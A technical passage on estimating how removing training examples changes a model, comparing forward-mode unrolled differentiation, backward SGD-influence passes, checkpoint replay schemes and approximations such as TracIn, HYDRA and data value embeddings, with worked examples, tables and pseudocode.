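To find the effect of removing a single example, it is normally better to train again without it, provided the random seed and batch order were kept. This replayed run takes one ordinary gradient per step and gives the exact answer. Calculating the response takes at least about as much computation on top of the original training, and it gives only a first-order estimate.

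More examples don't change the comparison much, because the computation for both methods grows in proportion to the number of examples. In one test, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 50 models without each of 20 random subsets of the data, or 1,000 models in total. Predicting the results with unrolled differentiation also required 1,000 group responses, one for each subset in each of 50 original runs.

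Qiao and colleagues timed both options on ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters. They calculated the response after training, from saved parameters, so the times exclude the original training run.

| Dataset | Response for one example | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | 184.5 s | 468.7 s |
| LFW, 984 photographs of faces | 85.0 s | 77.4 s |
| CelebA, 10,000 photographs of faces | 31.9 s | 87.7 s |

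Computing the response took slightly longer than retraining in one case and less than half as long in the other two. A Hessian-vector product takes more arithmetic than a gradient, so the two faster results are probably due to details of the implementation. Even the fastest computation was less than three times as fast as retraining, which is a modest saving of time for an approximate answer.

Convenience, rather than the time for one example, is part of the case for computing responses during training. The responses are ready when training ends, with no second pass through the data, which helps when data arrive in a stream that nobody keeps. They are also available at every step of training. *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation* (2023) develops a related estimate of the leave-one-out parameters to assess a model whose training has not converged. However, the researcher must choose the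 examples or groups before training starts. Choosing them later requires replaying the original run or having saved its parameters.

The K response vectors can also share work, because they are all computed with the same parameters and batches. The program loads each batch once, runs the network once and reuses the intermediate values for every Hessian-vector product. Graphics processors are good at applying the same operations to many vectors at once. If training is instead replayed K times, the parameters soon differ between runs, so each run needs its own forward and backward passes.

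Another advantage is precision. In a large dataset, removing one example may change a test loss of 0.8 by only 0.00000001. Ordinary 32-bit numbers near 0.8 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the losses of the original and replayed models could round to the same number. Differentiation computes the small change directly, without subtracting two nearly equal losses. It also avoids the noise that a new initialisation and batch order add to fresh retraining, but the result is still particular to one run. Bae and colleagues warn that the effect of removal on any single training trajectory "may be noisy and idiosyncratic", and averaging the response over many runs multiplies the computation again.

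Finally, a stored response works for any measurement, including one chosen after training. A researcher can multiply r_T by the gradient of the measurement, which could be a test loss.

### Combining responses to predict other removals

The method saves the most computation when predicting the effects of removing many different groups, because a group's response is the sum of its members' responses. A thousand tracked examples have about 10^301 subsets, far too many to retrain a model for each, but a thousand stored vectors give a first-order prediction for any subset. In Qiao and colleagues' image experiments, adding a stored vector to the model took about a millisecond. The initial computation may therefore be worthwhile for someone who faces a long series of unpredictable deletion requests.

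The sum has the same kind of error as the four-point example, where the response to removing all the data was less than half the true change. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that the error becomes unreasonable after enough deletions and that extra computation cannot reduce it. Adding up effects may also be less accurate for closely related examples than for random ones. This matters because someone is likely to want to remove a person's or publisher's documents together, and those documents often resemble one another.

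Gunn's alternative also uses forward mode, but it follows random combinations of examples. It gives every training example a random weight and carries the derivative for the weighted combination through training, repeating this for k combinations. To predict the effect of removing a subset, it weights each result by the overlap between that combination and the subset, then averages. The contributions of all the other examples cancel on average. Storage now depends on k rather than the number of examples, and the measurement can still be chosen after training. The method also carries second and higher derivatives, which account for interactions between removals. Its accuracy guarantee depends on these higher derivatives shrinking quickly enough.

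The cancellation is imperfect, so the estimates are noisy. For the first-order part, the noise is roughly √(m/k) times the square root of the sum of all the examples' squared effects, where m is the number of examples removed and k is the number of combinations. If a million examples have effects of equal size and the program follows 10,000 combinations, the noise in the estimate for one example is about ten times its effect. For a group of 10,000 examples that all change the measurement in the same direction, the noise is only about a tenth of the group's effect. Random combinations are therefore better suited to large groups or unusually influential examples than to ranking typical ones.

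Gunn tested the method on microgpt, a very small language model, by predicting what its loss on the name "max" would have been if it had never seen 18 names containing the letter x. Training lasted 1,000 steps with one name per step, and the test used 500 random combinations. Because this is still half as many vectors as steps, the experiment shows that the predictions can work but does not yet show a large saving. A straight-line prediction was not accurate enough here, even with the exact derivative, so the higher-order terms were necessary.

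### Operations that complicate the derivative

Automatic differentiation returns a number for almost any training program, but the number is useful only if the update changes smoothly between the original run and the run without the example. Several common operations can violate this condition.

Gradient clipping limits the length of the update. If the batch gradient G is longer than a threshold c, the program replaces it with cG/‖G‖, which has the same direction and length c. Suppose G changes at the rate G′, and let d = G/‖G‖ be its direction. The clipped gradient then changes at the rate

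(c / ‖G‖) (G′ − (d · G′) d)

The subtraction removes any change along G, since lengthening a gradient that is already being clipped does not change the clipped result. For example, G = (3, 4) has length 5, and with c = 1 the clipped gradient is (0.6, 0.8). If G changes at the rate (0.3, 0.4), which is along its own direction, the clipped gradient does not change. If G changes at the rate (−0.4, 0.3), which is at right angles to it, the clipped gradient changes at a fifth of that rate. Clipping therefore alters both terms of the recursion, and the step matrix is no longer I − η_t H_t.

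A program that differentiates the complete update, including clipping, applies this formula automatically. Qiao and colleagues leave clipping out of their derivation, which introduces some error. When they removed 20 per cent of the data and varied the clipping threshold, the error was largest at intermediate thresholds. It was small at very low thresholds, which shrink every step, and at high ones, which rarely take effect.

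Even the correct formula applies only while the gradient stays on the same side of the clipping threshold. A batch may be clipped only because it contains an outlier with a huge gradient. Removing that outlier would stop the clipping and give the other examples in the batch a stronger effect. The point where clipping stops can't be determined from the derivative at ε = 0.

Activation functions with corners cause a similar problem. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. If removing an example moves a unit's input across the corner, the gradient jumps, but the Hessian on either side does not reflect that jump. GELU has nearly the same shape with a rounded corner, so its second derivative reflects the change in slope. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use GELU in their concrete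 experiments, and Gunn replaces microgpt's ReLU with it. Gunn also increases a small constant in the Adam optimiser that keeps a division from becoming too sensitive.

These changes are reasonable when designing a new training run, but they don't help with an existing ReLU model, because the smoother program would have produced a different model.

Batch normalisation complicates what it means to remove an example. It rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch, so an example affects the other examples' losses as well as its own. Scaling down the gradient of its own loss leaves its effect on the other losses in place. The response and a replayed run that drops only that gradient measure the same effect, but neither removes the example completely.

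Training also involves decisions that have no derivative, such as stopping when the validation loss starts to rise. If the run without the example would have stopped 200 steps earlier, the response does not include the effect of that change, because the recursion keeps the number of steps fixed. A fair test of the derivative has to fix the stopping point in the replayed run too, but a developer retraining in practice would probably let it change.

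## The same derivative in hyperparameter optimisation and meta-learning

The recursion for the response is a special case of the one researchers already used to tune settings such as the learning rate, because the removal weight ε is mathematically another setting.

### An inner run and an outer choice

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and training does not normally change, such as the learning rate or the strength of weight decay. Choosing them well is a two-level problem. The inner level is training a model with given hyperparameters, and the outer level is evaluating those hyperparameters by the model's error on separate validation data. The simplest approach is to train with many settings and keep the best. If the derivative of the validation error with respect to each hyperparameter is available, a program can instead adjust them all in the direction that lowers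 the error.

Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, has the same structure, but its outer quantity can be much larger than a few settings. For example, it may be the initial parameters from which a model learns new tasks.

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, write the inner run as a sequence of updates. With y_t for everything the optimiser keeps between steps (the parameters and, for example, the momentum) and φ for the outer quantities, each update has the form

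y_{t+1} = Φ_t(y_t, φ)

Let Z_t be the matrix of derivatives of y_t with respect to φ, with one column for each outer quantity. The chain rule gives

Z_{t+1} = A_t Z_t + B_t, starting from Z_0 = 0

Here A_t is the derivative of the update with respect to the state y_t, and B_t is its derivative with respect to φ with the state held fixed. (B without a subscript is still the batch size.) The term A_t Z_t carries forward the effect φ has had through earlier steps, and B_t adds the direct effect of φ on the current step. If E is the validation error, its gradient with respect to φ is ∇E(y_T) Z_T.

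Z_0 is zero because the settings do not affect the starting point. In the meta-learning example, where φ is the starting point, Z_0 is the identity matrix and every B_t is zero. For plain SGD, Z_T is then the product of all the step matrices.

### One example's weight as the outer quantity

Now let φ be the removal weight ε of example k, and let the inner run use plain SGD. The update is

Φ_t(θ, ε) = θ − (η_t / B) Σ_{i in batch t} ∇ℓ_i(θ) + ε (η_t / B) δ_t ∇ℓ_k(θ)

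Each part of the general recursion has a counterpart in the recursion for the response:

- The state y_t is the parameter vector θ_t. There is only one outer quantity, so Z_t has a single column, r_t.
- Differentiating the update with respect to θ at ε = 0 gives A_t = I − η_t H_t, the step matrix.
- Differentiating it with respect to ε gives B_t = (η_t / B) δ_t g_t, the new contribution from the example's gradient.
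- The validation error E becomes the measurement m, so ∇E(y_T) Z_T becomes ∇m(θ_T) · r_T.

Substituting these gives r_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) r_t + (η_t / B) δ_t g_t, the same recursion as before. The match also holds with momentum. If r_t and the momentum derivative s_t form one long vector, with r_t on top, the two earlier equations become a single recursion with

A_t = [ I − η_t H_t, −η_t μ I ; H_t, μ I ] and B_t = (δ_t / B) [ η_t g_t ; −g_t ]

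where a semicolon starts a new row of blocks.

For plain SGD, the derivatives with respect to the removal weight and an ordinary hyperparameter have the same step matrix and differ only in B_t. In the table, G_t is the batch gradient, and the original run is assumed to use a constant learning rate η and no weight decay.

| Outer quantity | Direct effect on one update, B_t |
|---|---|
| Learning rate η | −G_t |
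| Weight-decay coefficient λ | −η θ_t |
| Removal weight ε of example k | (η / B) δ_t g_t |

In the earlier example with the points 0, 0, 0 and 4, the batch gradients at the three steps are −1, −0.5 and −0.25, and the step matrix is 0.5. The derivative of θ with respect to the learning rate is therefore 1 after the first step, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 after the second and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 after the third. Raising the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.6 should therefore move the final parameter from 0.875 to about 0.95, compared with an actual result of 0.936.

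### Real-time recurrent learning

The recursion predates its use in hyperparameter tuning. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates after each item using the same weights. Training the network requires knowing how those weights affect the hidden state through all the earlier items. Williams and Zipser's real-time recurrent learning (1989) tracks this effect as a derivative, which it updates along with the state. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) also credits 1987 work by Robinson and Fallside.

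Franceschi and colleagues point out that their recursion has the same structure as Williams and Zipser's. A training run is like a recurrent network whose hidden state is the parameter vector:

| | Recurrent network | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| State carried from step to step | Hidden units | Model parameters |
| New input at each step | Next item in the sequence | Next batch |
| Quantity whose effect the derivative follows | Network weights | Hyperparameter or removal weight |

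The memory needed for the derivative grows with the size of the state times the number of weights, but not with the length of the sequence. A network with 1,000 hidden units, all connected to one another, has a million recurrent weights and needs a billion derivatives. *Online hyperparameter optimization by real-time recurrent learning* (2021) gives this memory requirement as the reason machine-learning practitioners rarely use the method. According to *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026), the method is practical mainly for networks with a special structure, such as one in which each hidden unit feeds back only to itself. Removing one example from a training run is easier, even though the state is far larger, because the derivative is taken with respect to only one quantity and is therefore a single vector.

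### Using the derivative before training ends

Because Z_t is available at every step, a program can adjust the hyperparameters while the model is training. Franceschi and colleagues tried this on a speech-recognition network with more than 15 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate, the momentum and the weight given to a second training task, adjusting them every 200 batches. The network classified 62.0 per cent of the test frames correctly after 164 minutes, compared with 60.4 per cent after 300 minutes of random search. When they instead ran a fixed number of epochs before each adjustment, they saw no appreciable progress in 24 hours.

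This method is faster, but once the program changes φ, the stored derivative no longer matches the current setting. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such derivatives stale, though it notes that recurrent learning still converges if the learning rate is small.

Suppose the program in the four-point example uses a learning rate of 0.5 for two steps and then 0.6 for the third. The carried derivative becomes 0.4 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.65, whereas it would be 0.48 in a run that used 0.6 throughout.

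Unrolled differentiation avoids this error because ε stays at 0 for the whole run. Each r_t is therefore the exact derivative for the model at step t, and researchers can use these derivatives to track how an example's predicted effect changes during training.

### A few hyperparameters or a million examples

Forward mode suits hyperparameters because there are usually few of them. The speech experiment needed only three derivative vectors. Estimating the effect of removing each example from a dataset of N needs N vectors, and the computation grows with the number of vectors.

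Franceschi and colleagues ran into this difficulty in an experiment with 5,000 images of handwritten digits, 2,500 of which they had given wrong labels. They assigned every image its own weight and adjusted the weights to lower the error on 5,000 correctly labelled validation images. Because there were so many weights, they switched to reverse mode, which *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) had already used for thousands of hyperparameters.

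Gunn's method, described earlier, can keep using forward mode because it follows random combinations of examples rather than each example separately. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, choose the combinations to suit a set of test cases.

They first work backwards from a combination of the test cases to get one influence score for every training example, then use these scores to weight the examples in a forward pass. This produces a single vector with one entry per model parameter. The dot product of this vector with a test case's gradient measures how closely that case's own influence scores match the scores used as weights, so one forward pass is enough for all test cases. Their experiments included a language model with 92 million parameters, much larger than the networks on which Mlodozeniec and colleagues computed separate responses,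 but the method only approximates the individual scores.

### Improving a weight and removing an example

The digit experiment differentiates with respect to example weights, as attribution does, but uses the derivative to adjust the weights. The program changes the weights a little, trains again and computes a new derivative at the new weights. After many repetitions, the researchers discard the examples whose weights have reached zero. Training on the remaining examples and the validation images gave a test accuracy of about 90.1 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for all the data and 90.5 per cent for only the correctly labelled images.

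Attribution normally computes the derivative once, at ε = 0, and extrapolates to ε = 1. In the four-point example, this predicts a final parameter of 0.125 without the point x = 4, but the true value is 0. One can instead extrapolate halfway, which gives a parameter of 0.5, then train again with x = 4 at half weight and recompute the derivative. It is now −0.873 rather than −0.75, and extrapolating the remaining half gives 0.063. The extra training run halves the error, but for a single removal a replayed run is still better.

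In *HYDRA*, Chen and colleagues represent removal as ε = −1/N. This step is small when N is large, but it still removes the whole example, so the extrapolation is no shorter.

Tuning and attribution also tolerate different errors. For tuning, a derivative that is twice too large but has the right sign still shows which way to move, and the program can check each adjustment against the actual validation error. Predicting the effect of removing data requires the right size as well. Chen and colleagues argue that attribution is nevertheless less vulnerable to accumulated errors, because it never feeds the derivative back into the weights. An optimiser that keeps following a biased derivative can drift far from good settings, so this is a reasonable defence of an approximate ranking, but a weaker one of predicted effect sizes, which nobody can check without retraining.

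### Who first computed the response this way

Mlodozeniec and colleagues were not the first to compute the response with forward mode, although they believed they were. They cite the 2017 work on hyperparameters only as the meta-learning counterpart of their method.

The 2017 paper comes close to estimating the effect of removing an example. In an appendix, Franceschi and colleagues timed their forward method on a digit classifier with 199,210 parameters, trained for 1,000 steps. The outer quantities were the learning rate, the momentum and a varying number of example weights, and the running time grew linearly with the number of outer quantities. For each weighted example, the program had to carry forward the derivative of the parameters with respect to that example's weight. When all the weights are 1, this derivative is the response with the opposite sign. But the experiment was meant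 to measure running time, and the appendix does not use the derivatives to predict what would happen without an example.

*HYDRA* applied unrolled differentiation in forward mode to training data attribution four years before the paper by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who do not cite it. Chen and colleagues gave the exact recursion and ran it. They followed 500 pictures of clothing through 200 epochs of training a network with 61,706 parameters, using Hessian-vector products at each step, and used the results as the standard for judging faster methods.

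The method they recommend for practical use leaves out the Hessian of the loss but keeps weight decay. With plain SGD and the sign convention used here, it is

r_{t+1} = (1 − η_t λ) r_t + (η_t / B) δ_t g_t

This still accumulates the example's gradients along the actual training path, but it no longer accounts for how later gradients change in response. In the four-point example, which has no weight decay, the three contributions add up to −1.34, whereas the exact response is −0.75. How much this matters in real networks depends on their curvature and on the training schedule.

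Besides objecting to the computing time, Chen and colleagues argue that Hessian-vector products are prone to the same errors as finite differences, which estimate a derivative by comparing gradients at two nearby points. This objection does not apply to automatic differentiation, which computes the product exactly apart from rounding.

*Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*, by Luo, Ren and Barber, is another forward method from before 2025. It carries an estimate of the parameters of each leave-one-out run. Subtracting the original parameters from that estimate leaves a vector d_t that follows

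d_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t^{−k}) d_t + (η_t / B) δ_t g_t

where H_t^{−k} is the batch Hessian without example k's contribution, still divided by B. This is almost the response recursion, but the method removes the example completely instead of differentiating with respect to its weight. It approximates only how the remaining gradients change as the parameters move. For quadratic losses that approximation is exact, which is why the same correction gave the true change in the four-point example.

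A drawback of the correction is that each removed example has its own step matrix, so the estimate for a group is no longer the sum of the estimates for its members. The paper's accuracy guarantees also cover a narrower setting than deep learning, and its simulation of early stopping used logistic regression with 1,000 data points.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues added a different use of the recursion. They computed responses in many independent training runs and used them to predict how the whole distribution of trained models would shift, including changes in spread that an average would not show.

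## Computing the derivative backwards from a prediction

To find the change in only one measurement, a program can skip computing the response vectors. It starts from the measurement's gradient at the end of training and works backward through the updates. This single pass gives ∇m · r_T for every training example.

### The same sum from the other end

Substituting the closed form of r_T into ∇m · r_T gives

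∇m · r_T = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} (η_t / B) δ_t ∇m · (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}) g_t

Each term is a product of step matrices with the vector ∇m on the left and the vector g_t on the right. Forward mode starts from g_t and multiplies right to left, while reverse mode starts from ∇m and multiplies left to right. Matrix multiplication is associative, so both give the same answer, and both need only matrix-vector products. Franceschi and colleagues derive the same equality for their general recursion.

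To go backwards, set u_T = ∇m(θ_T) and apply one step matrix at a time:

u_t = (I − η_t H_t) u_{t+1}

The prediction is then

∇m · r_T = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} (η_t / B) δ_t u_{t+1} · g_t

The vector u_t is the gradient of the final measurement with respect to the parameters at step t. Adding a small vector v to θ_t and continuing with the same batches would change the final measurement by about u_t · v. Leaving example k out of update t moves θ_{t+1} by (η_t / B) g_t, so it changes the measurement by about (η_t / B) u_{t+1} · g_t.

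The recursion for u_t doesn't depend on k, so the program can use the same vector to score every example in the batch. Forward mode needs a separate r_t for each example.

### The SGD-influence algorithm

Hara and colleagues turned this recursion into an algorithm. They call the true difference between the replayed and original parameters the SGD-influence, and later papers use that name for their method of estimating it. The training phase saves what the backward pass will need, and the inference phase goes through it in reverse:

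```
TRAINING PHASE
θ ← initial parameters
for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1:
    save θ as θ_t, with η_t and the list of examples in batch t
    G ← average gradient of batch t at θ
    θ ← θ − η_t G
save θ as θ_T

INFERENCE PHASE, for one measurement m
score_k ← 0 for every training example k
u ← ∇m(θ_T)
for t = T − 1, T − 2, …, 0:
    load θ_t, η_t and batch t
    for each example k in batch t:
        score_k ← score_k + (η_t / B) u · ∇ℓ_k(θ_t)
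    u ← u − η_t H_t u
return every score_k
```

The program has to score the batch before it updates u, because an example's gradient is not multiplied by the step matrix of its own step.

Computing the scores takes little extra work, because the program already needs the dot product of u with the batch gradient to find H_t u. That dot product is the average of u · ∇ℓ_k(θ_t) over the batch, and multiplying each term u · ∇ℓ_k(θ_t) by η_t / B gives example k's score for that step. A full pass backwards through training therefore takes a fixed multiple of the computation used for training, whatever the size of the dataset.

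If the measurement in the four-point example is the final parameter itself, then ∇m = 1. The step matrix is still 0.5 and η/B is still 0.125.

| Step t | u_{t+1} | Gradient of x = 4 | Added to its score | Gradient of each zero | Added to its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −3.25 | −0.40625 | 0.75 | 0.09375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.21875 | 0.5 | 0.03125 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −4 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |
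| Total | | | −0.75 | | 0.125 |

Both totals match the forward calculation.

With momentum, the matrix for one step is not symmetric, so the backward pass has to use its transpose. The pass carries a second vector q, the gradient of the measurement with respect to the momentum, which starts at zero. At each step the program computes p = η_t u − q, adds p · ∇ℓ_k(θ_t) / B to the score of each example in the batch, and then replaces u with u − H_t p and q with −μp. Setting μ = 0 gives the algorithm for plain SGD. The second vector doubles the memory needed for each measurement.

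Even with unlimited memory, the backward pass gives only the number ∇m · r_T, not the vector r_T, so it cannot be used to evaluate m at θ_T + r_T. This matters when m is strongly curved. Suppose m in the four-point example is the loss on a test point at 2. Removing x = 4 raises that loss by 1.37. The backward pass predicts a rise of 0.84, while evaluating the loss at the parameter predicted by forward mode gives a rise of 1.13.

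### Storing the parameters

The backward pass uses the parameters in reverse order, from θ_{T−1} to θ_0, but training normally overwrites each one as it produces the next. Forward mode avoids this problem because it uses the parameters in the order training produces them.

Applying automatic differentiation to the whole run at once would require storing the result of every operation in every step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier. SGD-influence stores only the parameters between steps and repeats the calculations within each step when needed. Storing them for the earlier model, with a billion parameters and 10,000 steps, still takes 40 TB. If training used Adam, storing its running averages as well would roughly triple that.

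For their larger image networks, Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last of 20 epochs, which cuts storage to a twentieth. This gives the exact derivative for a different intervention, in which the example is present for the first 19 epochs and missing from the last. They used the scores to find harmful training images, removed those images and trained again. Test error fell, and retracing one epoch worked about as well as retracing all 20, so they concluded that one epoch is enough in practice.

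That is good evidence for using the short version to find harmful images, but not for using it to measure the size of an effect. An epoch in their digit experiment has about 780 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. If the curvature stayed fixed at 0.1, one more epoch would leave only 2 per cent of an earlier effect, so an image's last use would account for nearly all of the total effect. At a curvature of 0.001, it would leave 96 per cent, and the short version would miss most of the total. Bae and colleagues add that the short version cannot assess data that appeared only early in training, including everything from the first stage of a two-stage run.

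Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira (2021), in *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions*, store only the final parameters and use them in place of θ_t at every step of the last epoch, reasoning that the parameters change little by then. The table gives the storage for their digit classifier and what each method would predict for x = 4 in the four-point example. Every step in that example uses all the data, so each step is an epoch.

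| Parameters stored | Digit classifier, 20 epochs | Predicted effect of removing x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 38.64 GB | −0.75 |
| Every step of the last epoch | 1.932 GB | −0.406 |
| Final parameters only | 0.0012 GB | −0.391 |

Almost all the error comes from dropping the earlier epochs. Reusing the final parameters adds little, though it could add more in a network whose curvature was still changing during the last epoch. Suzuki and colleagues found that removing the images with the worst scores under their method improved accuracy about as much as using the scores from Hara and colleagues' last-epoch version. They did not compare the scores with the true effects of removal. Their method saves only storage, since it still computes a Hessian-vector product for every step it retraces.

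### Running training in reverse

If training uses momentum, the program can also recover earlier parameters by reversing the updates. Given θ_{t+1} and the momentum u_{t+1} (here the running sum of gradients, not the backward vector), it adds η_t u_{t+1} to θ_{t+1} to get θ_t. It then computes the batch gradient at θ_t, subtracts it from u_{t+1} and divides by μ to get the previous momentum, u_t. With perfect arithmetic, the program would not need to store parameters from earlier steps.

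On a real computer, multiplying by μ during training rounds away some information, and dividing by μ later magnifies the resulting error. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* solves this by storing only the lost information, which allows an exact reversal. At μ = 0.9, this takes about a two-hundredth of the memory needed to store every step, because multiplying by 0.9 loses roughly 0.15 bits per number, while storing the number itself takes 32 bits.

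Engstrom and colleagues chose not to use this method because reversal causes numerical precision problems in practice. It also doesn't work for plain SGD, where recovering θ_t from θ_{t+1} would require already knowing the gradient at θ_t.

### Replaying from checkpoints

The REPLAY algorithm saves a few checkpoints and recomputes the parameters between them. If training is deterministic, it can recover the parameters θ_t by starting from any earlier checkpoint and repeating the updates. The repeated updates must use the same batch order, the same random changes to the images and the same values for any other randomness.

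Saving every second set of parameters would halve the storage but require T/2 extra updates. REPLAY reduces storage much further by placing its checkpoints recursively. For example, after a run of eight steps, the program has only θ_0 and the final parameters θ_8, but the backward pass needs θ_7 down to θ_0.

1. It trains from θ_0 to θ_4 and saves θ_4, then continues to θ_6 and θ_7, saving both.
2. It uses θ_7 and θ_6 for the backward pass and deletes them.
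3. It recomputes θ_5 from θ_4, uses both and deletes them.
4. It returns to θ_0 and treats the first half in the same way, saving θ_2 and θ_3 and later recomputing θ_1.

The program never holds more than four sets of parameters and repeats 12 updates in all. Here it divides each stretch into two, but it can divide it into any number of segments k. Engstrom and colleagues show that REPLAY stores at most about k log_k(T) states at once and takes about 1 + log_k(T) times as many updates as ordinary training, including the original run. For the model with a billion parameters, trained for 10,000 steps with plain SGD, these formulas give:

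| Segments k | States stored at once | Memory | Updates, relative to one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 108 GB | 14.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 160 GB | 5 |
| 100 | 200 | 800 GB | 3 |

Even the setting in the last row needs a fiftieth of the 40 TB required to store every step. The backward pass also has to compute Hessian-vector products, in addition to these updates. Ilyas and Engstrom, whose method MAGIC applies REPLAY to the weights of training examples, put the total compute for each measurement at three to five times that of training in practice.

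*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source attribution library, offers REPLAY's scheme and an alternative that uses more disk space but recomputes less. The alternative's computation grows in proportion to the number of steps N, and its disk space in proportion to √N. One way to get this scaling is to save every hundredth state of a 10,000-step run, then recompute the states in between, a hundred steps at a time, starting from the end. This keeps about 200 states and repeats each update at most once.

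Outside language and image models, *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to estimate how each demonstration in a robot's training data affects the performance of the final control policy.

Recomputing the parameters adds no approximation, so REPLAY gives the exact derivative apart from rounding. But an exact derivative can still be useless, and when Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, it often returned infinite values. They had to modify the routines so that the result changed smoothly with the weights. Forward mode would have had the same problem, since it computes the same derivative.

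### One measurement or many

The backward pass is most useful when a researcher can express the question as one number. Hara and colleagues used the average loss on a validation set. Its gradient is the average of the individual gradients, so they needed only one pass to find the training images that hurt the model overall.

Quirke and colleagues did something similar on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on 130 million tokens, most of them from texts related to hazardous knowledge, and combined the questions of a biosecurity test into one measurement. The backward pass gave each token a separate score. Retraining without the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random tenth raised it by 0.003. They trained only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, which made each saved state far smaller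 than the full model.

Separate predictions for 1,000 test examples require 1,000 values of u. A program can process several of these together and recover each θ_t only once, but every u still requires its own Hessian-vector product at each step. Running MAGIC separately for each example would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen and colleagues tested how much accuracy remains with fewer backward passes. They used the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual measurements across models retrained on random subsets of the data. With 1 per cent of the training data removed, a separate backward pass for each of 500 test images gave a score of 0.91. Their best method scored much lower, at 0.34 with 50 backward passes and 0.45 with 100, and it also needs a forward pass for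 each backward one. On a small language model it scored 0.39 and 0.55, compared with more than 0.99 for all 500 passes. Simpler methods using the same number of passes did worse.

Forward mode has the opposite limitation, because it needs one vector for each removed group, regardless of the number of measurements. With 20 publishers and 1,000 test questions, forward mode needs 20 vectors and the backward pass needs 1,000. With a million documents and one test question, forward mode needs a million vectors and the backward pass needs one.

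| Removed groups | Measurements | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| One | One or many | A replayed run without the group, which gives the exact answer |
| A few, known before training | Many, or not yet known | Forward mode, with one response per group |
| Many, or not yet known | One or a few | Backward pass, with one u per measurement |
| Many | Many | An approximation from combinations, such as Gunn's or Chen and colleagues' |

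## Approximations that use few checkpoints or drop the curvature

Exact unrolled differentiation computes a Hessian-vector product at every training step, and it needs either one vector per removed example or one backward pass per measurement. Several methods reduce this work by simplifying the product of step matrices. If P_t is the product of the step matrices after step t, the response is r_T = Σ_t (η_t / B) δ_t P_t g_t. P_t describes everything later training does to the effect of leaving the example out of update t, so simplifying it always loses some of that information.

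### TracIn and HYDRA leave out the curvature

The simplest choice is P_t = I, which amounts to setting every Hessian to zero. The fast version of HYDRA, described earlier, does this apart from weight decay. Without weight decay, its prediction for a measurement is

Σ_t (η_t / B) δ_t ∇m(θ_T) · g_t

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from a different argument and arrives at nearly the same formula. Each update changes the measurement by about the dot product of ∇m(θ_t) with the change in the parameters. Example k's share of this is −(η_t / B) ∇m(θ_t) · g_t. Adding up the shares and reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of removal:

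Σ_t (η_t / B) δ_t ∇m(θ_t) · g_t

The exact backward pass uses u_{t+1}, the gradient of the final measurement with respect to the parameters just after step t. HYDRA and TracIn replace it with ∇m, the measurement's gradient, which HYDRA evaluates at the end of training and TracIn evaluates at step t, as if training stopped there. In practice, TracIn evaluates both ∇m and the gradient of the example's loss at a handful of saved checkpoints and ignores which batches contained the example, so it also doesn't account for when the example was used.

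Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, derive the first-order term that TracIn lacks. With the sign convention used here, it comes from writing the recursion as a change per step, r_{t+1} − r_t, and adding up the changes:

r_T = Σ_t (η_t / B) δ_t g_t − Σ_t η_t H_t r_t

TracIn has only the first sum. The second accounts for how each step's gradient responds to the displacement built up over earlier steps. In the four-point example, adding the second sum, 0.59, to the first, −1.34, gives the exact response. Schioppa and colleagues point out that the first sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A change to the loss at one step also contributes only one term to it, although that change should affect every later step.

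Leaving out the curvature causes larger errors in steeper directions. In the earlier 100-step run with fixed curvature, it gives a multiplier of 10 in every direction, which is nearly right for a curvature of 0.001 but ten times too large for a curvature of 1. The influence function, by contrast, is accurate only in steep directions. TracIn should therefore do comparatively well after short training runs, when few directions have settled.

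Schioppa and colleagues also tested how long influence scores stay accurate. They computed scores at one checkpoint of BERT, a language model, then continued training with the same batches, subtracting a hundredth of one example's loss at every step. The scores predicted the changes in test loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then hovered around zero. The researchers attribute this to the runs with and without this change drifting so far apart that no first-order estimate can work. However, scores from a single checkpoint leave out all the later step matrices, so they would become inaccurate even if the exact derivative didn't, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

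### Data value embedding replaces the Hessian with gradients

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* keeps the product of step matrices but builds each Hessian from the gradients of the examples in the batch:

H_t ≈ (1/B) Σ_{i in batch t} ∇ℓ_i(θ_t) ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)ᵀ

The outer product of a vector g with itself, g gᵀ, is the matrix that turns any vector v into (g · v) g. With this approximation, a program can compute the effect of later training from gradients alone.

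The method gives each use of an example its own vector, called a data value embedding. For example k at step t, it is

e_{t,k} = (η_t / B) P_t ∇ℓ_k(θ_t)

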